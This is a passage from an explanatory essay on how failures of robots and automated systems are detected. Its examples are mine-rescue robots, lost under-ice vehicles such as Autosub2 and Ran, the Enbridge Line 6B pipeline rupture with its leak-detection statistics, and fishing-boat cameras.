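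A safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot. One operator admitted not concentrating much on safety "because I know there's people watching them". In a real disaster there would be no observers, so the operator would have to watch for safety too. In further tests, each observer could write down every dangerous moment, and the researchers could compare that list with what the operator had noticed to measure the detection probability directly.

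### The robots at Pike River

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, trapping 29 men. The army sent in a remotely operated robot, which broke down 550 metres along the entrance tunnel after reaching water, according to RNZ's *Robots in the Pike River Mine*. Its photographs showed a cap lamp that belonged to a miner who had escaped. A second robot went in on 24 November. That afternoon the mine exploded again, and the police gave up hope of a rescue. The Pike River Royal Commission concluded that nobody had attempted a rescue because too little was known about conditions underground.

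The company's receivers sent in another robot in March 2011. International Coal News reported that it travelled about 1,600 metres to a loader that one of the survivors had been driving, then got caught in a ditch while reversing. The smaller robot it carried for getting around obstacles also failed.

The robot got stuck, but its pictures still reached the surface. TEPCO also received pictures from the reactor robots it lost at Fukushima. The tunnel pictures showed investigators its condition as far as the loader, and the receivers thought it looked fine apart from some drooping power cables. The robot had also taken gas and temperature readings. It couldn't show what lay beyond the loader or what the tunnel had looked like before the later explosions.

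New Zealand Police say in *Police release full footage of robot which entered Pike River Mine* (2017) that they gave the Royal Commission the entire video, more than 13 hours, in August 2011. Some files are out of order, and the video has duplicates and blank stretches that the police say were there when they received it. A blank stretch could come from a failed camera, a lost signal or a copying error, and an investigator would need the robot's log to tell which.

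People also interpreted the video differently depending on what they wanted to know. In July 2011, the police showed extracts to some of the miners' families, including a scene of two workers in breathing apparatus beside the robot at the tunnel entrance. When footage of two men and a robot inside the tunnel appeared in the media in 2017, people asked whether the mine had been too dangerous to enter. The police denied deliberately withholding anything. They had shown the families only extracts because much of the material was indistinct or showed an empty tunnel.

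In June 2020, a recovery team brought one of the military robots from 2010 out of the mine. Anna Osborne, whose husband died there, said this showed that teams could get in and bring evidence out (RNZ, 2020).

### Better than sending no one?

A rescue team could reasonably reply that how well a robot is observed matters little while people are trapped. If the tunnel may explode, the alternative to a badly observed robot is often to send nobody. *Mobile robots in mine rescue and recovery* (Shoureshi, Kravitz and colleagues, 2009) presents robots as scouts that go ahead of the rescuers and report hazards. At the Sago mine in West Virginia in 2006, rescuers had to keep stopping to set up equipment and took more than a day to reach the trapped miners, only one of whom survived. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, the roboticist William Whittaker argues that a robot could have started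 while officials were still deciding whether it was safe to send people.

Six miners died when the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah collapsed in August 2007, and ten days later another collapse killed three of the people trying to reach them, according to the US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Crandall Canyon Accident Investigation*. Rescuers also lowered a robot down a borehole. Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse* reports that it travelled about seven feet and showed little except rocks, mud and hanging wire mesh. The crew left it in the hole overnight, the ground shifted, and they never got it out.

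The robot search failed and cost $35,000, but nobody died in it. Losing the robot probably didn't hinder the investigation much. MSHA reconstructed the collapse from phone calls, alarms, earthquake sensors and the accounts of miners who had been elsewhere in the mine, and it blamed the mine's design.

The reply is right about whether to send the robot, but it doesn't settle what rescuers should conclude when the robot finds nothing. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that someone is trapped in a particular space, and their robot detects people 76% of the time, like the team in the competition, and never gives false alarms. If it finds nobody, the chance that someone is there is still 0.12/0.62, or about 19%. With that much risk of missing someone, the crew might do better to leave the space marked as unsearched than to cross it off its list.

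Rescue robots have mostly had to meet a different standard. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), from CRASAR, the rescue robotics centre that coordinated the World Trade Center teams, calls the robots used there successful because they improved on existing tools, rescuers used them often, and professionals accepted them. It also notes that there were no survivors for anyone to find. Those three criteria are fair tests of a new tool, but a robot could meet all of them and still miss many victims.

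Better records need not delay a rescue. Murphy recommends that every operator's control unit be able to record and replay the robot's video, so other rescuers can check it while there is still time to go back.

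## Underwater vehicles lost beneath ice shelves

A rescue robot that drives out of radio range is usually still close to people, who may eventually reach it. An autonomous underwater vehicle beneath an Antarctic ice shelf can be dozens of kilometres from anybody, under hundreds of metres of ice. If it doesn't come back, nobody has seen what happened, its recorder is lost with it, and the researchers may not know where it stopped.

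An ice shelf is the floating edge of a continental ice sheet. Seawater melts the shelf from below, and scientists need measurements from that water to predict how fast Antarctica will lose ice. An instrument lowered through a drilled hole measures only one spot, so they have to send a vehicle to survey a whole area.

### Out of contact

These vehicles operate autonomously on conventional programming. Before a dive, engineers give the vehicle a route and rules for dealing with obstacles. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so the vehicle can't use satellite positioning, as King (2021) explains in *Robotic exploration beneath the ice*. Acoustic beacons could guide it, but they reach only tens of kilometres and are hard to place where ice covers the sea. The vehicle therefore works out its position from its starting point, its heading and its speed over the seabed, which it measures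 with sonar. It also uses forward-pointing sonar to detect obstacles, and turns back if it can't steer over or under them.

Sound also carries very little information. Autosub3, a British vehicle about seven metres long, could send digital data about 500 metres. The ship can follow a vehicle closely at the start of a mission, but after that the researchers have to wait, sometimes for more than a day.

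In open water, a vehicle in trouble can drop a weight, float up and radio its position, but beneath an ice shelf the same response leaves it pressed against the ice. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, describe the few options for recovering it. A remotely operated vehicle might reach it if it is stranded within a few hundred metres of the ice edge. Farther in, a team that knew its exact position could drill down with hot water, but this would be very expensive.

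### Autosub2 and an inquiry without a wreck

In early 2005, engineers from Britain's National Oceanography Centre sent Autosub2 about 25 kilometres under the Fimbul Ice Shelf. It returned with the first image of the shape of an ice shelf's underside. On the next mission, on 16 February, they lost it beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the shelf's edge, according to Griffiths and Trembanis (2007).

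Accounts differ on what evidence the lost vehicle left. Fazackerley (2005), in *The ice pack may shut the door in our face*, reports "total silence" after the dive and says the £1.5 million vehicle tried to float to the surface. But the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* says a beacon gave the team its exact location, and Marine Technology News' *AUVs Under Ice* reports that the emergency beacon was heard, "indicating an abort". The centre ran the vehicle, so its account of the beacon is probably right. Nobody could reach the vehicle, even with its location known.

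The official inquiry board was less sure about the abort. It concluded that a technical failure had caused the loss but couldn't identify which one without examining the vehicle, and it judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). Presumably the beacon could have started in either case.

The board also estimated where the fault had originated, giving a 52% chance to manufacturing or assembly, 25% to maintenance, 14% to design, 7% to operations and 1% to outside causes. These figures are the judgments of a group of experts who discussed each probability until they agreed. The experts advised taking more care with electrical connectors and wiring.

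The board could draw firmer conclusions about the organisation, because it could still question the people who built the vehicle. It found that they had used sound engineering practices but had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk, which it called a major management weakness.

Autosub2's last mission was number 383. On mission 384, in July 2005, its successor Autosub3 suffered a network failure, aborted and surfaced. It was in open water, so the engineers recovered it, and later tests showed bad joints throughout its wiring. Autosub2 may have had a different problem, but the incident shows how an assembly fault could trigger an abort, and how easily engineers can investigate a failure when they have the vehicle.

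### Ran disappears

Ran, a seven-metre vehicle owned by the University of Gothenburg, had a much longer record under ice. In 2022 it spent 27 days surveying beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf and travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. In January 2024 it returned to Antarctica aboard the South Korean icebreaker Araon.

The underwater vehicle Ran completed several dives under Thwaites Glacier but didn't appear at the meeting point after the expedition's last planned dive. As *Underwater droid AUV Ran has gone missing under an Antarctic glacier* (2024) describes, the Araon interrupted its voyage home, and the team searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing.

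Some early reports got the place or the date wrong. The headline of *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) uses the popular name for Thwaites, but ITGC, the international research programme on that glacier, says that Ran's last mission was to Dotson. ITGC dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but the "Doomsday Glacier" article had already reported on 31 January that Ran had disappeared "this weekend". The loss therefore happened around 27 or 28 January.

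Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led the project, told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that more than 40 missions below ice had given the team confidence, but "in the end, the challenging environment beat us". Forty safe returns are limited evidence of safety, because a vehicle with a 5% risk of loss on every mission would still have about a one in eight chance of surviving all 40.

Investigators could explain a third loss, that of Autosub3 in the Celtic Sea, because the vehicle was recovered. The team estimated its position from its emergency beacon, and another ship collected it from the seabed a few weeks later. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* explains that a faulty navigation sensor had sent it the wrong way, and that it then hit the seabed and got tangled in a discarded fishing net.

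| Loss | Signal afterwards | Recovered | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosub2, Fimbul Ice Shelf | Beacon gave its position | No | Abort or power loss, equally likely |
| Ran, Dotson Ice Shelf | None found | No | Unknown |
| Autosub3, Celtic Sea | Beacon gave a rough position | Yes | Sensor fault, collision with the seabed, fishing net |

The team could locate Autosub2 from its beacon, but could not tell from the signal why it had stopped. For Ran, it is not even known whether the cause was a technical fault or a collision. A beacon signal would not have been enough to identify the fishing net as a cause.

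### Estimating survival from a few missions

Before sending another vehicle, its owner will want to know the chance of losing it. Dividing losses by missions treats a one-kilometre trip and a 100-kilometre trip as equal evidence. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a study early, and they often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which also works for distance:

S(x) = product of (1 − d/n) over every distance, up to x, at which a vehicle failed

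Here S(x) is the chance of surviving to distance x, d is the number of vehicles that failed at a given distance, and n is the number still running just before that distance. A mission that ends safely counts in n only up to the distance where it ended.

Suppose a team has run eight missions. These numbers are invented.

| Distance | Outcome | Still running (n) | Factor | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
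| 10 km | Returned | 8 | None | 100% |
| 20 km | Lost | 7 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 40 km | Returned | 6 | None | 86% |
| 50 km | Returned | 5 | None | 86% |
| 60 km | Lost | 4 | 3/4 | 64% |
| 80 km | Returned | 3 | None | 64% |
| 100 km (two missions) | Both returned | 2 | None | 64% |

Counting losses alone would give 75% survival, since six of the eight missions came back. But three of those six never went as far as 60 kilometres, so they couldn't show whether the vehicle would survive the whole distance. The estimate uses them only for the distance they covered. It is also sensitive to a single loss. If the vehicle lost at 60 kilometres had returned, the final figure would be 86%. These results provide no evidence about a mission of 150 kilometres.

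There was almost no data on ice shelves to put into this formula. Brito and colleagues told their experts that only two vehicles had ever attempted missions under ice shelves and that both were lost, one on its first mission and Autosub2 on its second. Losses in other waters weren't much of a guide. Users had lost eight of the first ten Seaglider underwater gliders, but apparently none of about 150 vehicles made by Hydroid. One Hydroid vehicle had been missing for ten months before someone found it almost intact.

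Autosub3 did have a long list of faults from open water, where it had survived all of them. Brito and colleagues therefore asked how likely each fault would have been to cause a loss under ice, and used that probability in place of a certain loss:

S(x) = product of (1 − p/n) over every recorded fault up to x

If all eight missions in the earlier example had come back, but faults had occurred at 20 and 60 kilometres, experts might judge that these faults would have caused a loss under ice with probabilities of 50% and 80%. The probability of surviving to 60 kilometres would then be (1 − 0.5/7) × (1 − 0.8/4), or about 74%. Faults that did no harm can thus serve as evidence about losses, as near misses do.

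### Ten experts and 63 faults

Gwyn Griffiths of the National Oceanography Centre had first judged the faults by himself, which critics found too insular. For the 2008 study, he and his colleagues recruited ten experts from outside the UK. Eight of them answered the main questionnaire, estimating the probability that each of 63 faults would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They had 1.5 to 20 years of experience. They also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5.

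In one fault, Autosub3 failed to home in on the ship and headed off in an uncontrolled direction until the crew stopped it with an acoustic command. The experts put the chance of loss from this fault at 0.1% to 10% in open water and 1% to 90% under an ice shelf. Averages weighted by confidence were 2% and 48%. Combining the same answers by multiplying instead of adding them halved the ice shelf figure to 24%. Brito and colleagues rejected that method because a single answer of zero makes the combined risk zero, which would have happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water.

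Some disagreements came from different assumptions. Before one launch, somebody noticed that the propulsion motor felt rough when turned by hand, so the team replaced the bearings. Five experts put the risk of loss under an ice shelf below 3% because the team had fixed the problem. Two gave very high probabilities because they assumed the vehicle would leave with the bad bearings. Brito and colleagues wanted those two to reconsider, but the two experts' estimates were reasonable if the purpose was to predict what would happen on a future launch if nobody checked the motor.

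The experts also differed in their overall estimates. Averaged over all the faults, one expert thought a fault under an ice shelf had a 7% chance of causing a loss, while another thought 39%. Brito and colleagues split the experts into optimists and pessimists and built a model for each group. The groups agreed about the worst faults. When the line of a recovery float came loose and jammed the propeller, the optimists put the chance of losing the vehicle under an ice shelf at 98% and the pessimists at 83%.

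Two of the researchers and the statistician Peter Challenor later published the approach in a journal paper, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010).

### How much risk to accept

These estimates were first used to plan a January 2009 campaign under the Pine Island Glacier. The centre's director, who was responsible for Autosub3, set the acceptable chance of losing it in advance. The limit took account of the vehicle's original cost, running costs and replacement cost. The director accepted more risk for a more ambitious set of missions.

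| Plan | Estimated chance of loss, optimists to pessimists | Accepted chance of loss | Monitored distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

Every risk estimate exceeded its limit, so the team had to reduce the risk or drop missions. The engineers redesigned a steering part that had failed and removed its faults from the calculation. They also decided that before the vehicle went under the ice, they would run it for some distance where they could still recover it.

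That second precaution helps because estimated survival falls fastest at the start. In one version of the curve, it drops from 100% to about 90% over the first 30 kilometres, and then only to about 88% over the next 70. If the vehicle survives the first 30 kilometres, its chance of surviving the next 70 is 0.88/0.90, or about 98%. The researchers used a smoother curve for planning and chose the shortest monitoring distance that met each limit, because monitoring takes expensive ship time.

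However, the limits don't quite match the calculations. Brito and colleagues calculated the effect of the precautions only for the optimists' model, which used two of the eight experts for ice shelves. A model based on the six pessimists would have given higher risks. The 2008 report also contradicts itself about who the optimists were. Its text names Barbara Fletcher and Clayton Jones, whose estimates both averaged about 7%, but its model uses Jones and Tom Curtin, whose estimates averaged 20%. If this was a mistake, it made the model's estimate more cautious.

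Setting a limit beforehand still lets the owner decide what the science is worth before anybody is on a ship with a vehicle ready to launch, and it helps engineers see which repairs would matter most. This is possible only because nobody is aboard the vehicle, as no research organisation would accept a 20% chance of losing a crew. But a limit based on the vehicle's price doesn't account for the possibility that the owner may never learn why it failed.

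### A collision under Pine Island Glacier

The sea in front of the glacier turned out to be free of ice, so the team began the full plan. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, report that the first three missions under the shelf went well. On the fourth, numbered 431, the collision avoidance failed 55 kilometres in, and Autosub3 hit the ice. It was damaged but returned to the meeting point on its own.

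The mission had also discovered a ridge on the seabed about 300 metres high, and the lead scientist asked for two more missions to study it. Three of the centre's own experts, including Griffiths, put the chance that the collision would have destroyed the vehicle at 58%. They added this to the model, which gave a risk of loss of about 5% for each new mission and 9% for the two together. The director approved both missions, and Autosub3 completed them after a short test in open water. Over the whole campaign it covered 510 kilometres under the ice.

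The 9% was probably too low. The published curve gives 9% only if each mission's 100 kilometres include the 48 kilometres of monitored travel, but the scientists wanted about 100 kilometres under the ice. If the vehicle travels 48 kilometres in open water and then 100 under the ice, the same curve gives about 8% per mission and 15% for both. This is still below the 20% the director had accepted, although that limit was meant to cover the entire campaign.

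The estimate stayed this low after such a serious near miss mainly because the model combined the incident with about 40 earlier missions in open water, where there was no ice to hit. Over the four missions under the shelf alone, one incident with a 58% chance of loss averages about 15% per mission. Four missions are far too few to rely on, and the team planned the next two more carefully, with turning points well away from where the glacier meets the seabed. But the gap between 5% and 15% shows how much the estimate depends on treating open-water missions as relevant experience.

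The safe return doesn't settle the matter. Autosub3 would probably have survived the last two missions even at 15% each.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

The collision shows the method's main weakness. Experts can judge how dangerous a known fault would be under ice, but their list contains only faults that happened elsewhere. A new kind of failure caused by ice won't be on the list until a vehicle survives it. If Autosub3 had sunk on mission 431, the engineers would have known it was lost but not that its collision avoidance had failed.

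Asking more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. All eight experts worked from the same short descriptions, which Griffiths had written. One of them based several answers on a graph from Griffiths' earlier work, so those answers weren't independent opinions. Brito and colleagues noticed this and recommended that the expert judge the faults again. But they queried only unusually high answers, and they expected the corrections to produce a more optimistic result. An expert who had misunderstood a fault and rated it too low would have been less likely to hear from them.

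Past missions are also a poorer guide to how a vehicle will perform after it has been modified. Autosub3 once headed off out of control because engineers had removed a sensor, which unexpectedly affected its navigation. On another mission, a newly designed steering motor overheated on its first use, and the vehicle spent most of the mission going in circles. Autosub2 had earlier failed after connector problems led to a major rebuild. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose*, a faulty altimeter on the trial mission let it plough into the seabed until it was too heavy to surface.

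A software update could have similar effects without changing anything an engineer would see on deck. The safest approach is probably to keep the old missions in the record but give them less weight after each important change, although deciding how much less requires another expert judgement.

Problems among the people who prepare the vehicle, such as fatigue or a rushed schedule, don't appear in a fault list until something breaks. *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* criticises existing methods for concentrating on technical faults and neglecting human and organisational influences, and proposes a model that includes them. This fits the Autosub2 inquiry, which attributed 77% of the likely causes to assembly and maintenance.

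### Rehearsals and return points

More recently, teams have tried to find faults while they can still act on them. The team behind the Australian vehicle nupiri muka spent three days with a panel of specialists in polar vehicles before the vehicle's first Antarctic season. One resulting practice was a mock mission, in which the vehicle follows the real route towards the ice, stops just short of the edge and comes back. King writes that this should catch most systematic and human errors, such as a wrong setting.

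On the real mission, the vehicle spirals down beneath the ship and waits until the crew sends an acoustic command to continue. If any reading goes outside its permitted range on the way in, the vehicle returns to the waiting point. This simple form of onboard fault diagnosis only has to detect that something is wrong, not identify the fault.

The team also increased the distance gradually. At the Sørsdal Glacier in 2019, nupiri muka went 200 metres under the shelf, then 500 and then 700. The next year, near Thwaites, it began with trips of one kilometre under sea ice and worked up to 30.

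Returning to a safe point is much better than floating up under ice, but it requires working motors and navigation. The newer rule might have brought Autosub2 home if a false abort command stopped it, but not if it lost power. Short trips can't show how a part will perform after three days at sea or what the ice looks like farther in. Wåhlin helped write the panel's 2018 recommendations, and Ran had already made several successful dives in the season it vanished.

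The University of Gothenburg plans to go back. Its *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says a donation and the insurance money are paying for a new vehicle made by Kongsberg, which is expected to arrive in the winter of 2026–27.

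## Pipeline leaks: what sensors find and what people find

Research teams have lost too few vehicles under ice shelves for anyone to calculate how often failures there are noticed, but pipeline leaks are common enough to count. Pipelines run for thousands of kilometres, mostly buried and often far from any town. When an American company reports a leak to the regulator, it usually has to state who or what identified it first. Few other industries have such direct evidence of how often instruments find failures and how often people do.

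Most leak detection is conventional automation. Software applies fixed calculations to measurements from the pipe and raises an alarm if they suggest a leak. A human controller, who can start and stop the pumps remotely, then decides how to respond.

### How software infers a leak

Control rooms receive their telemetry through a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects pressures and flows and carries commands back to the pumps and valves. Leak detection software uses the same measurements to do a kind of bookkeeping:

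missing oil = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in oil held in the pipe

The last term is the difficult one, because the amount of oil a pipe holds changes with pressure and temperature. The Canadian company Enbridge therefore used a model of each pipe's length, diameter and elevation to calculate the expected flow and pressure in each section. The software raised an alarm when the flow meter readings differed from the calculated values by more than a set threshold. It had 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour alarms. A large leak shows up within five minutes, while the loss from a small one has to accumulate for longer before it can be distinguished from measurement errors.

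*Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), written for the US pipeline regulator PHMSA, explains that these errors are a percentage of the flow, so a busy pipeline can lose a lot of oil without triggering an alarm. Enbridge's Line 6B carried about 11.9 million gallons a day in 2010. If software on such a line could detect only losses above 1%, a leak of almost 119,000 gallons a day could go unnoticed.

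A lower threshold detects smaller leaks but causes more false alarms from measurement errors. In the following invented example, the software checks the balance once an hour, and the errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the flow.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms on an intact pipe | Chance per check of noticing a 0.5% leak | A 1% leak | A 1.5% leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of flow | One every 44 hours | 16% | 50% | 84% |
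| 1.5% of flow | One every 31 days | 2% | 16% | 50% |

The higher threshold removes 94% of the false alarms, but the smallest leak then has only a 2% chance of being noticed at each check. The software checks again every hour, so it should eventually catch a continuing leak if the errors are random. But a meter that always reads slightly wrong can hide the same leak every time.

Shaw and colleagues say that sensors outside the pipe, such as fibre-optic cables, could detect much smaller leaks, and detect them much faster. But companies mostly prefer software that uses the meters they already have, because digging along an old pipeline is expensive.

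### The rupture of Line 6B

Enbridge's controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, operated Line 6B, a pipeline that ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. At 5:58 pm on Sunday 25 July 2010, the pipeline burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed the next 17 hours in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

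The rupture set off three alarms almost at once, two for abnormal pressure and one because the Marshall pump station had shut itself down. Within five minutes, the controller also received a 5-minute alarm from the leak detection software, the type that indicates the largest leaks. Under Enbridge's procedures, three such signs together meant that the controller had to stop the line immediately and the shift lead had to make emergency calls.

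The controller was already stopping the line for a shutdown planned for that evening, so the alarms looked like a side effect. The analyst who interpreted the leak software's output blamed column separation, in which low pressure lets some of the oil turn to vapour and leaves a bubble in the pipe. Column separation and a rupture look similar from a control room because in both cases oil seems to be missing. The leak alarm soon cleared, which reassured the controllers, although such alarms always clear once the flow stops.

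Column separation was a natural first guess but a poor explanation on Line 6B. Analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, and one analyst told investigators that column separation explained about three in five. Few of the controllers had ever experienced a rupture. But column separation usually happens where a pipeline crosses high ground, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The records showed only three alarms attributed to it on Line 6B, none of them near Marshall.

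### Two restarts and a telephone call

The night shift started the pumps again at 4:04 am, and a leak alarm followed eight minutes later. Enbridge required controllers to shut down the line if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. A shift lead instead followed a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe, so the pumps ran for about an hour. By the end, the controller was pumping oil in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the Sarnia terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. The controller told a colleague there that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

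Before the second attempt, a shift lead asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst called it false because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, because once the staff had accepted column separation as the cause, they had a reason to dismiss every later alarm that might have shown they were wrong. They restarted the line at 7:20 am and pumped for another half hour. The controller said afterwards that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong".

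On the next shift, another controller reviewed the data and noticed that the pressure had dropped sharply on Sunday evening. At 10:16 am, a shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager thought it unnecessary. "We haven't had any phone calls," the manager said, adding that people would see or smell a rupture in such good weather. The manager agreed to a third start.

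Before that could happen, a worker from a local gas utility called at 11:17 am, 17 hours and 19 minutes after the rupture, to say that oil was getting into a creek. The staff began closing valves within about a minute.

The NTSB estimates that Enbridge pumped 683,436 of the 843,444 gallons released (81%) into the broken pipe during the two restarts, in about an hour and a half of pumping. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By October 2011, Enbridge put the cost of the response and clean-up at about $767 million.

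### The witnesses Enbridge never heard from

The manager was right that people would smell the oil. A resident had called 911 at 9:25 pm on Sunday, more than six and a half hours before the first restart, to report a very strong smell of "either natural gas or maybe crude oil". Firefighters searched with a gas detector, which probably couldn't register the oil unless they were very close to it, and left before 11 pm. More people called during the night and the next morning, and the dispatcher told them firefighters had already investigated.

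Control room staff did not learn of this until the utility worker called. If the dispatcher had called Enbridge on Sunday evening, the company might well have found the spill before pumping in four-fifths of the oil that eventually escaped.

The controllers in Edmonton, like the supervisor of the search robots in the Kentucky cavern, had received the evidence but not recognised it. Residents noticed that something was wrong, but the emergency service they warned didn't tell the company. The NTSB concluded that Enbridge's staff had mistaken the absence of calls for evidence that the pipe was intact. A lack of calls is weak evidence unless the company knows that a witness's report would reach it.

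Enbridge had made a similar mistake before. In March 1991, its Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and controllers kept pumping for more than an hour, blaming column separation and faulty instruments. The accident spilled 1.7 million gallons and led to the ten-minute rule. Canada's National Energy Board, then Enbridge's regulator in its home country, also found that staff had not followed approved procedures in 2010.

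At Marshall, the existing software had already raised the right alarm, so more sensitive software would not have helped much, but better training might have. Controllers practised on a simulator that had no leak software alarms, and they never trained together with the analysts and supervisors. The NTSB recommended joint training twice a year. It also criticised procedures that didn't make staff rule out a leak first, which seems more important because restarting a broken pipeline can spill large amounts of oil into a river, while stopping an intact one only delays some deliveries.

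### Who found 197 releases

Shaw and colleagues examined the reports that companies filed with PHMSA between January 2010 and early July 2012. Of 766 releases from pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, they focused on the 197 along the right-of-way, the strip of land a pipeline runs through. Most of the others happened on company property, where staff can check the equipment more easily. The last column covers 28 releases from the pipe itself, each of more than 29,230 gallons.

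| First to identify the release | All 197 releases | The 28 larger releases |
|---|---|---|
| Control room (controller, SCADA or leak software) | 33 (17%) | 13 (46%) |
| Other employees and contractors, including patrols | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) |
| Public and emergency responders | 59 (30%) | 8 (29%) |
| Whoever caused the damage | 11 (6%) | 0 |
| Pressure tests and other | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Not stated | 32 (16%) | 0 |

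People outside the control room were first to identify at least 122 of the 197 releases, or 62%. Most of the reports that left this field blank were for small spills, for which companies could file a shorter form. Excluding the blank reports raises the share first identified by the control room only from 17% to 20%.

The control room did much better with the larger releases, as expected of software that looks for missing oil. Among the other 169, it was first in only 20, or 12%. But a release's size depends partly on how quickly it is detected, because an unnoticed leak keeps growing. Line 6B was the largest release in the sample, and it would have been less than a fifth as big if the controllers had believed the first alarm.

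These figures depend on how staff respond to alarms as well as on how well the instruments work. Companies reported that leak detection software was functioning during 86 of the releases and helped to detect 17 of them, or 20%. In some of the other cases, the software may have raised an alarm that staff dismissed. Shaw and colleagues suspect that procedures allowed controllers to ignore alarms or restart pumps during several of the larger releases, so Line 6B was probably not unique.

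The researchers also had to accept the companies' reports as written. They list the leak software on Line 6B as not functional, although NTSB describes its alarms in detail. The staff did have to correct some of its settings during the first restart, but the entry "not functional" omits that the software had warned them the evening before.

Both columns also leave out undetected leaks, which makes the percentages easy to misread, especially in remote places. Suppose a pipeline has 100 leaks, of which instruments find 20 and passers-by find another 60. The instruments then account for 25% of the known leaks. If the same pipeline ran through an empty desert, they would account for 100%, even though they still found only 20 of the 100 leaks. A rising share for instruments could therefore mean better instruments or fewer witnesses. Telling these apart requires an estimate of the undetected leaks.

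### Newer counts

*Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, an article in Pipeline Technology Journal, makes a similar argument using 1,976 incidents on American gas transmission and gathering lines from 2010 to 2024. How companies discover incidents varies with the cause of the failure and the type of pipeline, and is linked to how quickly they shut the line down. Comparisons between companies can reverse after accounting for how each one finds its incidents.

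The United States had 22% fewer pipeline incidents in 2025 than in 2021, according to API, the oil industry's trade association, which cites PHMSA's data. The total alone doesn't show who found the leaks or whether there were fewer leaks to find. Long-term comparisons are even harder because PHMSA's *Pipeline Incident Flagged Files* leave out some types of line and the reporting criteria have changed substantially. The criteria may change again, since PHMSA (2026) has proposed a new definition of the property damage that makes an accident reportable.

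European companies reported nine spills in 2024 from about 32,000 kilometres of oil pipeline, two of them caused by thieves. *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines* (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) describes how five of the nine were found. Local residents noticed one under a driveway, a member of the public reported another, and an employee visiting a pumping station saw oil gushing from the drains. Pressure drops revealed the other two, which were the largest of the five and included the year's largest spill, of 487 cubic metres. That fits the American pattern, but five spills are too few to show whether the share found by instruments has changed.

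Cech and colleagues expect automated leak detection to make spills smaller, which is plausible. But they say there is too little data to establish any trend in how fast companies detect leaks, so the newer counts don't show that instruments have overtaken people at detecting leaks.

### Does machine learning help?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples to tell leaks from normal operation, instead of relying only on a fixed model of the pipe. In principle, they could learn to recognise the harmless disturbances that cause so many false alarms. Some developers have reported nearly perfect accuracy, but *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) shows how much such results can depend on the test. It re-examines a system for pipelines that carry gas and liquid together, using operating conditions that were absent from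 the system's training data.

Under those conditions, the system missed 10.2% of the periods with a leak and raised a false alarm in 34.1% of those without one. If one period in a thousand contained a leak, only about one alarm in 380 would be real. Controllers would soon learn to explain such alarms away, as they did in Edmonton. A simpler neural network had similar overall accuracy but a false alarm rate of 16.4%, so overall accuracy alone can hide the difference that matters most to a controller. These results come from one dataset, and according to the audit, predicting performance on a working pipeline would require a field study.

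Machine learning has done better at finding methane from space. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH₄ point sources* (2025) reports tests on images from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station. A conventional method produced more than 79,000 false alarms. The best version of the machine learning model produced about 5,600, roughly 93% fewer, and still found one of the highest numbers of real plumes.

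The model looks for plumes of gas in occasional images, so it can't replace continuous monitoring of a pipe. It can't detect an oil leak by its missing volume or warn a controller within five minutes. But it could find some of the leaks that are missing from both columns, because it doesn't depend on a resident smelling the gas or a company having fitted a meter.

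## Cameras on fishing boats and what crews report

Pipeline companies often learn of leaks from passers-by, but the crew are usually the only witnesses to what happens on a fishing boat at sea. Fishers must record in a logbook what they keep, what they throw back (discards) and any contact with protected animals such as dolphins and albatrosses. Some are too busy to write everything down, and honest reports can cost them money, because governments sometimes close fishing grounds where too many protected animals get caught. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, cite research on an Australian sardine fishery in which crews reported only 1.9% of the dolphin deaths that government observers recorded.

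Several countries have responded by putting cameras on the boats. This makes fishing a good place to study how crews report when they know that somebody may check. The cameras are ordinary video equipment, and people still do most of the checking.

### How the checks work

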